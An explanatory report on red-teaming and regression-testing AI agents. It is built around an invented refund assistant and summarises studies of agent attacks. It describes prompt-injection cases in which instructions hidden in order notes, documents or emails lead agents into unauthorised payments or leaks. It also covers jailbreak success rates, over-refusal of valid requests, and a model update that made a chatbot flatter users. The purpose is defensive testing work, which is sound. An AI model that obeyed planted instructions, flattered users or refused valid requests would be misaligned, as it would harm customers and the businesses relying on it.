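These experiments used simple test programs. Niu, Qu and colleagues argue in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) that a failure in such a program may be the program's own fault and may not occur in any product that people use. They therefore tested three real products, OpenClaw (an open-source agent that operates a user's computer) and two variants of it. They planted fake passwords and keys, ran 406 attack tasks with each of five models, and checked where the secrets turned up and whether the agents had followed the attacker's instructions.

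*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 205 test cases run on six products of this type. Two of the products used the same model, Kimi K2.5, and the table compares their results.

| Model | Products compared | Attacks | Success rates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw, SeClaw | All 406 tasks | 69.7%, 21.9% | Niu and colleagues |
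| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw, SeClaw | All 406 tasks | 21.9%, 20.9% | Niu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenClaw, SeClaw | Instructions hidden in documents | 58.0%, 71.0% | Niu and colleagues |
| All five models | OpenClaw, SeClaw | Malicious plugins | 100%, 0% | Niu and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenClaw, KimiClaw | Spreading to other computers | 8.3%, 66.7% | Wang and colleagues |

SeClaw is a version of OpenClaw with extra security. It helped GPT-5.4 a lot, did almost nothing for Opus 4.6, and made Gemini worse at resisting hidden instructions. Niu and colleagues think Gemini had been leaving secrets out of its messages on OpenClaw, but filled them in on SeClaw because its more rigid tools have required fields. That could explain leaked passwords, but it's less clear why it would make a model more likely to follow instructions in a document.

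The plugin result has a simpler explanation. In OpenClaw, a malicious plugin runs as ordinary code and never passes through the model, so a safer model wouldn't stop it. SeClaw's users are safer partly because it does less than OpenClaw and doesn't load that kind of plugin.

The Kimi figures are less precise because the 205 cases are split across 13 categories, averaging about 16 each. A few lucky attacks would change a category's percentage a lot, but a gap between 8% and 67% is still hard to explain by chance.

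The model also matters. GPT-5.4 failed 69.7% of the time on OpenClaw. Moving it to SeClaw reduced that to 21.9%, and so did staying on OpenClaw and switching to Opus 4.6. A company that tested only the model or only the software around it would have missed one of these options.

### Cost, comparison and the testers

Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that product-specific testing takes much more human effort than benchmarking. Most of that effort goes into deciding what to test, and running the tests can be cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about 120 dollars in model fees for their whole experiment, though they also had to design the tools and rules themselves. The amount of testing should also depend on what the product can do. A chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours needs much less testing than one that pays out money, and a firm limit in the payment software leaves less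 to test.

Results from product tests are also hard to compare. If one team finds four problems in a shop's assistant and another finds nine in an airline's, the counts don't show which product is safer. Defenders of product testing can reply that the shop needs to know whether its own assistant will pay 900 dollars to a stranger, not how it compares with an airline's, and that it can use a standard suite when it chooses a model. That is enough for the shop, but not for a regulator or an insurer who has to look at hundreds of products. Microsoft's scheme would at least give the teams' reports the same headings, though Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open how far the field should standardise and warn that single frameworks are often too restrictive.

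The most difficult objection is that the results depend on who does the testing. Majumdar and colleagues agree that the field pays too much attention to models and too little to the systems and people around them. But they report that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for red teaming, so an exercise can be done mainly for show. They add that many testers know little about law, ethics, or the languages and societies in which people will use the product. Microsoft brings in specialists for subjects such as medicine, and checking what the system did leaves less room for opinion. Neither measure helps if a weak team never thinks to test the order notes, and its report can then look the same as a strong team's report on a safe product.

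### Simulated workplaces

Newer suites try to get some of the benefits of both approaches by simulating the environments where agents work. The most ambitious is *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), which has more than 50 simulated environments in 14 fields, including working copies of Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. Its attack goals come from more than 60 real policies and regulations, along with risks specific to each use. For each goal, a program checks the state of the environment after the attack, for example whether an unauthorised payment went through.

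The suite contains 3,876 attack tasks and 2,806 ordinary ones, which test whether an agent is still useful. In one attack, harmless-looking items in an email, a chat message and a calendar note combine to make the agent send money to the attacker. Almost all agents refused when the researchers simply asked them to pursue the malicious goals, but the prepared attacks often had high success rates. In simulated customer service, attacks planted by a third party succeeded 75.1% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro in Google's agent framework and 23.4% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

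Agents generally did worst on harms made up of ordinary-looking steps, such as sending customer data to the wrong place, and best on plainly forbidden content. Most jailbreak suites test for forbidden content, so a good score may reflect the part of the problem developers have already worked on most.

Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 in two agent frameworks, OpenAI's and OpenClaw. Third-party attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's framework and 35.6% in OpenClaw, and attacks by the user succeeded 58.8% and 38.6% of the time. The agent completed about 80% of ordinary tasks in both. The researchers attribute the lower rates to OpenClaw's design, but they developed the attacks against GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework and replayed them unchanged. Attacks tuned to one framework will probably work better there, so some of OpenClaw's advantage may come from the choice of attacks.

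Building all this took 17 specialists 20 months and about 16,000 hours of work, plus $120,000 in model fees. Few companies could afford that for one product, but the platform is open source, so they can share the cost.

The shop would still need to test its own product, because neither DTap's copy of PayPal nor AgentDojo's simulated bank contains the shop's payment software or private rules. A simulation also starts every test in a known state, which makes results repeatable. But Microsoft's video service was vulnerable because one of its components had become outdated, and finding that kind of problem requires testing the service as it actually runs.

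## How a structured red-team exercise is run

Testing a live product takes planning, because testers who start attacking without a plan may break something customers rely on or find failures that nobody else can repeat. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, free guidance from a non-profit best known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, divides the work into eight steps, four of which come before any attack is run: set the scope, understand the system, identify threats, design attacks, run them, assess the risks, decide what to fix, and retest.

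### Working back from the damage

The shop with the refund assistant would start by asking what the assistant must never do. Majumdar and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a product to answer this while the product is still an idea, because the answers often bring out assumptions that nobody has stated. The shop's list might be:

- It pays out money the shop doesn't owe.
- It shows one customer another customer's orders or address.
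- It gives someone dangerous instructions.
- It refuses a refund that a customer is owed.

The team then works back from each outcome to the ways it could happen. A wrongful payment could result, for example, from an instruction in the order note, a lie in the chat, or ten refunds of 90 dollars on the same order, each under the 100-dollar limit.

The team then defines the threat model. For the first outcome, the attacker is a customer with an ordinary account and a free evening. The team should also write down whom it is leaving out, such as a dishonest employee or an intruder on the shop's servers. OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings, which is sensible because people who read a clean report tend to assume that everything was checked.

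### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

Some rules are easy to write, such as that any refund above 100 dollars without staff approval is a violation, whatever the assistant tells the customer. It's harder to write a rule for when the assistant promises a 900-dollar refund in the chat but no money moves. It's better to ask a lawyer before the test whether that promise binds the shop than to argue about it when the results are in.

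The rules also need to cover over-refusal, the wrongful refusal of a legitimate request. Suppose a customer writes, "Please ignore my last message, the mug did arrive, but it's broken," and the assistant mistakes this for a prompt injection and refuses a $20 refund. The customer has lost money, so the red team should record a failure, as it would for a wrongful payment. If 3 of 60 legitimate requests in a test end this way, a shop that receives 1,000 such requests a month could expect to wrongly refuse about 50 of them. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends running ordinary messages through any filters to see how often they raise false alarms.

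### Choosing the testers

A security tester will know how to get text into the note field and read the payment log. Someone from the refunds desk will know which stories customers invent. The shop also needs people who resemble its customers, including some who write in other languages, and at least one outsider.

Outside testers are useful because insiders' knowledge of a model can narrow the attacks they try. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One interviewee said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to base their attacks on that training, and so try attacks the developers have already prepared for.

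Subject experts can't stand in for users either. Another interviewee worked on an AI therapy product, and psychologists had advised on its questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them.

### How instructions shape the results

The instructions that testers receive also affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and attack methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined each type of harm, while others left testers to decide what counted as harm.

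The researchers started with the instructions from five real exercises with human testers. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three harms (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at one of three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker then wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against each of five open-weight models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. A separate model judged the replies.

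| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| How precisely they name the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The evidence is strongest for the precision of the instructions, because the researchers set it themselves. The most specific instructions did best for psychological harm, at 22.7%, but worst for physical harm, at 12.5%, compared with 14.6% for the broad version. Feffer and colleagues found that naming a severe physical harm triggered strong refusals in heavily guarded models.

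Examples seem to have the largest effect, but I wouldn't be the only reader to doubt it.

Each organisation included examples in every version of its instructions or in none, and judging by the averages, only two of the five included them. The comparison is therefore between two organisations' instructions and those of the other three, and the two groups differ in many other ways. The result for definitions has the same problem. Repeating the experiment with a frontier model, first as attacker and then as target, gave the same pattern, but this doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the rest of the instructions.

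No people took part in the simulations. A model may refuse to attack after reading a formal definition of harm, whereas a human tester might find the definition helpful.

The choice of harm affected the odds of a successful attack almost as much as the choice of model. A typical change of harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. A low count of failures in some area may therefore partly reflect the instructions given to testers. Testers asked to get harmful content out of the shop's chat window have no reason to look at order notes, but if they are asked to get money they aren't owed, by any route open to a customer, somebody probably will. The shop should keep these instructions with the results so that later readers know what the testers were looking for.

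### Access and a safe place to test

Some testers should have only the access a customer has, because that is the threat model. It's usually worth giving others the system prompt and the code as well, because a real attacker may have months, while the red team has perhaps two weeks. A tester who can read the payment code, for example, may notice a missing limit in minutes.

The safest place to attack is a copy of the product with invented customers and no real money. OWASP AI Exchange recommends giving the copy the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live product. A simple stand-in for the payment software would hide the missing limit, so the shop should run its real payment software and connect it to a fake bank. Testers should also enter notes through the customer's order form, so that the test includes any filters used on the live site.

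Before attacking, the team checks whether the controls work when nobody is trying to trick the model. One tester makes an honest request for a 150-dollar refund and sees whether it goes to a member of staff. Another sends a 900-dollar refund request directly to the payment software, bypassing the model. If the software accepts it, the team knows that the software doesn't enforce the refund limit, but still has to find out whether a customer can exploit this.

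### From a first success to a confirmed finding

Testers usually begin by hand because they don't yet know what to automate. A tester might notice that the assistant mentions an order note while answering a question about delivery, and wonder what else a note could make it do. Once the tester has written a note that makes the assistant issue a refund, an automated tool can try the note in other wordings and languages, repeating each version many times.

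The team records the full conversation, the note, the model version, the system prompt, the settings, each tool call and the payment log. It records failed attacks too, because saving only the successes can make an attack that works 2% of the time look completely reliable.

Next, a second tester follows the written steps on a fresh copy of the system. Suppose the note produces a refund in 7 of 20 runs, or 35%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 59%, so the record should include the count as well as the percentage.

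### How a panel judged 200 flaw reports

The best-documented example of judging such reports is a two-day contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest, in which 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

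The organisers had published documentation that made deliberately ambitious claims about the model, and they defined a flaw as behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. A panel from the institute and its safety partner judged whether the problem in each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. To save time, the panel ran quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed them. It sent most reports back to their submitters at the first stage.

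The panel most often rejected submissions because they showed just one example of a known kind of failure. It wanted evidence of a systematic flaw, since any language model will sometimes give a bad answer. One security engineer kept submitting single jailbreaks and grew frustrated as the panel rejected them. On the first day, the panel introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller prize, so the panel had stopped accepting them by the end of the day. The engineer learned to build a broader case and eventually won $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

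The panel's standard makes sense for a general-purpose chatbot, but not for every product. One 900-dollar payment proves that the shop's payment software has no effective limit, and the shop should fix the software without waiting for a pattern.

Because the panel had complete logs, participants couldn't hide failed attempts, and spot checks showed that some reports didn't match their own data. While reviewing reports, the panel also found a problem with its own setup. When OLMo's safety filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants had no way of knowing about it.

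Other decisions required judgement. The same request could be harmful or harmless depending on why the user made it, so refusing was sometimes the wrong response. Some content was illegal or taboo in one country and acceptable in another. The panel could ask legal experts for help. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company which can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

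One participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the documentation seemed to support legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave it, sometimes with invented information. In response, the panel changed the documentation to rule out legal advice, though the model would still have given it. McGregor and colleagues think the change makes harm to responsible users much less likely, but they don't offer evidence that such users read the documentation.

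### The finding record

A developer who wasn't present should be able to repeat the failure from the record alone. The invented example below includes the same kinds of information as Microsoft's scheme and adds the details needed to reproduce, fix and retest the failure.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Order note triggers a 900-dollar refund |
| Status | Confirmed, awaiting a fix |
| Found by | An outside tester on 2 December 2026; a second tester repeated it the next day |
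| System | Test copy with the live model version, system prompt, settings and permissions, and the real payment software |
| Actor and access | A customer with an ordinary account who wants money |
| Starting state | One delivered order worth 900 dollars, with no refund due |
| Steps | Put a refund instruction in the order note, then ask the assistant a routine question about the order (exact text in a restricted file) |
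| Correct behaviour | The assistant answers the question and pays nothing; any refund above 100 dollars goes to staff |
| Observed behaviour | The assistant answers politely and refunds 900 dollars |
| Evidence | Full transcript, tool calls and payment log |
| Reproduction rate | 7 of 20 runs |
| Weaknesses | The model follows instructions in notes; the payment software accepts any amount |
| Impact | High: nothing limits the size or number of refunds |
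| Likelihood | High: any customer can write a note and try again |
| Severity | Critical |
| Proposed fix | Enforce the limit in the payment software, cap total refunds per order, and stop notes from triggering refunds |
| Owner | Head of payments, with help from the assistant's developers |
| Retest | Repeat the original attack and variations, test the limit directly, and check that valid refunds still work |

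### Rating severity

The record has separate ratings for impact, which is how bad the result would be, and likelihood, which is how probable it is that someone will cause it. The next table compares the refund with three other invented findings.

| Finding | Impact | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900-dollar refund through a note | High: unlimited loss | High: open to every customer | Critical |
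| Another customer's address appears in a chat | High: the shop can't take it back | Low: once in 2,000 runs | High |
| Dangerous instructions after a rewording | Medium: a web search finds similar text | High: the trick is public | High |
| Refusal of a valid 20-dollar refund | Low: the customer can contact staff | High: 3 of 60 requests | Medium |

Some teams would score impact and likelihood from 1 to 3 and multiply them. The leaked address and the refused refund would then both score 3, although the leak could put someone in danger. The OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing severe outcomes just because testers rarely see them. A simple precaution is to rate every high-impact finding as at least high severity.

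Likelihood also differs from the reproduction rate. The note works in 35% of runs, but a customer who tries five times has about an 88% chance of at least one payment. OWASP AI Exchange recommends assuming that attackers already know the attacks in the test set, so likelihood depends on whether they can reach the place where an attack would work. For agents, it also recommends considering how much they can do without approval, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it.

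Separate ratings also help the shop choose a fix. A filter that catches some malicious notes reduces the likelihood but leaves the possible loss unchanged. A 100-dollar limit in the payment software reduces the loss from each refund, even if the model still follows the note. The shop would also need the cap on total refunds, because a customer could otherwise collect 900 dollars in nine payments.

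### Handing over the finding and retesting

The finding should go to someone with the authority to change the payment software. If it goes only to the people who write the system prompt, they will probably add a sentence there and leave the software unchanged.

After the fix, a tester sends refund requests directly to the payment software. The software should accept an otherwise valid refund of exactly 100 dollars and reject one of 100.01 dollars unless staff have approved it. The tester also repeats the original note, tries new wordings, and asks for a few refunds that customers are owed.

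At 95% confidence, twenty clean runs of the note only rule out an attack success rate above about 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes roughly 300 clean runs. The shop can then keep the attack as a permanent test.

### When the organisation doesn't want the findings

The interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest that real exercises are often much less orderly. The 17 interviewees included in-house testers, outside contractors, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. Ren's team used the first two interviews to refine its questions. The other 15 averaged 46 minutes, and the team then grouped the responses into themes.

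Eleven interviewees said red teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it came just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and perhaps a missed launch date. One contractor said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another interviewee's team paused the sensors that fed an AI weather forecasting system. The leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks.

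Testers can also be outnumbered and outranked. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. On another project, the whole red team was four part-time interns. A finding is harder to dismiss when it has a named owner and a payment log attached, but a junior tester still needs someone senior to insist on a fix.

Some organisations limited what testers could look for. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company didn't want to be the least compliant in its industry, but would "aim to be the second least". The interviewees also used little research on real users, and gave vague answers when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting.

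A sample of seventeen people, all working in China and partly recruited through one another, can't establish how common these problems are. The keyword lists may also reflect Chinese regulation. But the pressure to release a finished product on time exists everywhere, and the obvious remedy is to involve the red team earlier, while rules such as refund limits are still being designed.

### Looking after the testers

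Most of the work of checking a refund assistant is harmless, but testing it for violent or sexual content may harm the testers. Most of the companies in the interviews offered testers no formal psychological support. Testers relied on colleagues or kept quiet, and one felt guilty about adding to their distress.

One of the two women interviewed said her company had moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who objected had left or moved to other work, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. This looks like a failure of management, since the company had noticed the harm and responded only by shifting it to other workers.

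Testers still see disturbing material when attacks are automated, because people have to check some of the results. Feffer and colleagues used AI attackers throughout, yet still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output. A company can at least warn testers beforehand, limit the hours they spend on such material, let them decline it without penalty, and pay for counselling. It should do the same for members of the public who help with testing. The team behind the AI therapy product offered to meet test users who showed signs of distress, and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

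### What current rules and guidance ask for

The strictest rules apply to the companies that make the most advanced models, so they don't cover a shop that builds an assistant on someone else's model. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for these providers on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), and the Commission lists fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover among its powers. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, asks providers to test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks, with qualified teams and enough access and time (at least 20 working days for most evaluations). It also asks for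 independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. CSET lists red teaming among the code's example methods, alongside benchmarks and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task. In the United States, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft for NIST, sets out common terms for attacks and defences to inform later standards and practice guides. It focuses on attacks on agents, and NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December. The OWASP guidance is voluntary, but it is the most practical of these documents for the shop because it covers complete applications and explains how to test them.

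## The case for keeping each confirmed failure as a permanent test

Once the shop has fixed the 900-dollar refund, it has to make sure the failure doesn't come back. When software developers fix a bug, they write a short automatic test that reproduces it, confirm that the repaired program passes, and keep the test so that it runs after every later change. They call this regression testing. A regression is something that used to work and no longer does. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) note in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that developers often do this specifically to keep fixed bugs from returning.

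AI products need the habit more than ordinary software does, because more of the product changes and its owner doesn't control all of the changes. Any of these could bring the refund failure back:

- The vendor replaces the model, and the new one is more willing to follow instructions in notes.
- Someone adds a line to the system prompt before Christmas telling the assistant to be generous with unhappy customers.
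- The shop starts importing orders from a marketplace, and their notes skip the filter.
- A developer connects the assistant to the payment account that staff use, which has no 100-dollar limit.

The first is probably the hardest to avoid. Ma and colleagues looked at five models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released within 18 months. OpenAI had already announced retirement dates for four of them, so developers would have to switch models whether or not the next one suited their product. OpenAI had also twice replaced the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo, and developers who used that name couldn't see the change.

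Vendors also release updates they regret. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a change to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling it back three days after release.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests, including past failures, that runs whenever the model, prompts or document ranking method changes, and after major updates to the documents. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also recommends running tests when an agent's tools or permissions change.

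### What a pass rate hides

Suppose the shop has 400 test cases and is considering a new model. The old version of the assistant passes 380 cases (95%) and the new version passes 388 (97%). Anyone who sees only those two figures will probably approve the release, but the results look different when compared case by case.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 374 | 6 |
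| Old version fails | 14 | 6 |

The new version passes 14 cases that the old one failed and fails 6 that the old one passed, including the 900-dollar refund. The pass rate gives that case the same weight as one where the assistant left out the delivery date.

The two pass rates aren't enough to work this out, because with 380 and 388 passes, the number of lost cases could be anything from 0 to 12. The shop has to compare individual results, so it needs to have kept them.

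Averages catch large failures. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes statistical regression tests for agents, opens with an illustrative support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent model update. A team that measured its pass rate on Wednesday would notice that drop. But if an update broke six cases and fixed fourteen others, the pass rate would rise and the team wouldn't notice the six failures.

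Pass rates also stop being comparable when the test set grows. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) follows one application through more than 20 internal releases, during which its test bank grew from 59 scenarios to 133. The success rate fell as the bank became harder. A team that adds every new finding to its suite should expect a similar drop, and can compare two versions fairly only on cases that both have run.

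### Negative flips

Researchers have a name for the six lost cases. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define a negative flip as a test case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

NFR = (cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / (all cases)

For the shop it is 6/400, or 1.5%.

Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image classifier, trained on the same pictures from different random starting values. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on about 5.2% of the images without changing the overall accuracy. This happens because training can end at many different solutions with roughly the same error rate, each of which makes mistakes on different images.

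Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in language tasks, using BERT, a small language model of the time. Retraining BERT from a new random seed produced negative flips on about 2% to 11% of cases, depending on the task (4.3% on average). Real upgrades weren't much better. On one task, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but flipped 2.82% of cases from right to wrong, about eight times the gain. A follow-up, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), found that up to three in ten of a new model's errors were ones the old model hadn't made.

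Training can reduce negative flips, the cases that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) cut them by up to 40% by training an add-on that kept the new model close to the old one where the new one would otherwise go wrong. A company that uses a vendor's model usually can't do this, so it has to rely on testing.

Echterhoff and colleagues also point out that the flip rate ignores cases where both versions are wrong in different ways. This concerns them because users learn to work around a familiar mistake. With an agent, the new mistake could also do more harm than the old one. For example, one of the shop's six cases that fail under both versions might be a valid 20-dollar refund that the old assistant refused and the new one pays twice.

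### Regressions in language-model services

Ma and colleagues tested what happens when a developer keeps the same prompt while the vendor changes the model. They had the five GPT-3.5 models label 1,000 online comments and 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or not, using four different prompts, and treated each pair of models as a possible update.

Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. Across all updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where an update improved overall accuracy, at least one previously correct answer became wrong. The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. Moving from the March to the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo lowered accuracy on the comments by 9.6% for the simplest prompt and raised it by 5.1% for a prompt that included examples. The shop therefore can't learn from a vendor's test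 results how an update will behave under the shop's prompt.

Those models are no longer in use. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, repeated the exercise in August 2026 with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, to separate real changes from luck. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

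| Update | Type of question | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge (500) | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics (100) | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions (300) | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge (500) | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics (100) | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
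| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions (300) | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After every update, the model did reliably worse on some questions, even when its average score rose. Xu and Wu checked their method for false positives by shuffling the results between versions 1,000 times, and it almost never found a change. However, they chose tests on which scores still had room to rise or fall, so the percentages are probably higher than a typical product would see.

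Their results are a good argument for keeping tests permanently. In mathematics, 23 questions changed reliably between GPT-5.4 and 5.5, and 24 between 5.5 and Sol, but only 15 differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol, so some had changed and then changed back. A team that deletes a case because one new model passes it might do so just before the next model fails it.

None of these experiments involved attacks. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to security, where an updated model can be vulnerable to an attack that the old one withstood. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) gives an example from Google's open-weight models. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. There were only three searches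 per model, and the Gemma 2 figure varied a lot between them, but Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 in all three.

### Could the shop rerun only the risky cases?

Rerunning only the cases on which the model's answers already varied before an update would take less work than rerunning them all, but it could miss many of the cases the update breaks. Ma and colleagues ran each text 20 times and found that 63.8% of regressions involved texts on which the model had given the same answer every time.

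*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested a wider range of signals on small open-weight models, such as the new model's confidence in its answer and how far the two versions' outputs differed. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' outputs helped more often with hard mathematics and code. No signal was best across all tasks, or even across updates, and combining several rarely improved on the best single signal. Most of the signals require access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't provide.

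A shop with a few hundred cases should simply run them all.

### The objection that single cases are too fine a measure

Ma and colleagues support regression testing but think that treating every data point as its own test is "intractable". If 10.9% of predictions break at each update, about 33 cases in a suite of 300 would break every time, and a team that blocked a release over any broken case would never upgrade. Ma and colleagues would rather test "slices", groups of related cases, and raise an alarm only when a group's score falls past a threshold. In their data, 90% of the regressions on GitHub discussions occurred on toxic ones, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Overall accuracy wouldn't show this pattern, which a moderator would want to know about.

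A confirmed failure is worth tracking individually because someone reproduced it, decided that it mattered and paid a developer to fix it. There are also far fewer confirmed failures than routine test cases, which don't need the same attention. If the assistant correctly handles 48 of 50 routine delivery questions in one version and 47 in the next, it matters little which questions it missed.

A slice's score can hide a serious failure, just as an overall average can. If the shop puts 20 payment cases into a slice with a 90% threshold and only the 900-dollar refund case fails, the slice still passes at 95%. It makes sense to use slices for everyday quality and let a small number of severe findings individually block a release. The argument for permanent tests requires only that the shop keep every case and look at it, not that every case be able to block a release.

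### Turning the refund into a regression case

A finding record describes what happened and how to repeat it, but a regression case has to run without anyone reading the record and give the same verdict whoever runs it. Turning the record into a regression case takes more thought than one might expect.

1. Find the smallest input that still causes the failure. The original attack may include a long chat that had nothing to do with the result. A tester removes one part at a time and reruns what is left. The note worked in 7 of 20 runs, and an attack that works 35% of the time fails seven times in a row only about 5% of the time. So the tester should run each shortened version at least seven times before deciding that the missing part mattered.

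2. Save the starting state. This includes the customer's account, the delivered 900-dollar order, the note, and the date, because the return period might otherwise run out and change the correct answer. The shop freezes the order but not the assistant. Each run uses the current model, system prompt, filters and permissions, since those are what the case is testing.

3. State the correct behaviour. "The assistant behaves safely" is no use. "The assistant answers the delivery question and no money leaves the account" is better. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any result.

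4. Check the action. A script reads the payment log after each run. It should also look for anything else of value that the assistant gave away, such as a voucher or store credit.

5. Make sure the case can fail. The tester runs it on the version from before the fix, where it should fail about as often as it did originally. If it passes every time, the saved state or the script is probably wrong. The tester also needs one known good run, to confirm that the script accepts correct behaviour.

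6. Add reworded variants. These carry the same aim in other words and languages, and through other fields that the assistant reads. Without them, a developer could pass the test by blocking one sentence. (How far a fix extends beyond the wordings in the suite is a separate question.)

7. Add a legitimate twin. A customer whose 20-dollar mug arrived broken, and who mentions this in an order note, must still get the refund. The shop should also keep a valid 150-dollar request that must go to staff.

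8. Carry over the severity and the owner from the finding record. The owner decides what to do when the case fails and approves any change to it.

9. Write the rule for blocking a release. For this case, one wrongful payment in any run blocks the release until the owner has found the cause.

The second step is often the hardest. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that reproducing an agent's failure means controlling, replaying or at least logging every random element, and that current testing frameworks give limited support for this. Replaying recorded replies from the payment software would make the test faster and more consistent, but useless for this finding, because a recording can't show whether the current software enforces the limit.

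Each run also needs a fresh copy of the saved state. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage on some internal coding tests because it could read the history of earlier attempts. At the shop, a refund left over from the previous run could make the payment software reject the next refund, so the assistant would appear to have resisted the attack.

Pairing each failure case with a similar legitimate request matters because testing for only one behavior produces a product that overuses it. Anthropic learned this while building web search for Claude. An agent tested only on whether it searches when it should may end up searching for almost everything, so Anthropic also tested questions that didn't need a search.

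### Why the check should ignore wording

Two versions of a model rarely use the same words, so a test that compares text will report changes that don't matter. Xu and Wu measured how much this can affect a result on an instruction-following test that has a strict scoring rule and a loose one, which forgives small differences in format. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Sol lowered the score by 3.9 points under the strict rule but by only 0.04 under the loose one, so almost the whole decline was in formatting. That is a real regression for a program that expects an exact format, but not for a customer reading a chat.

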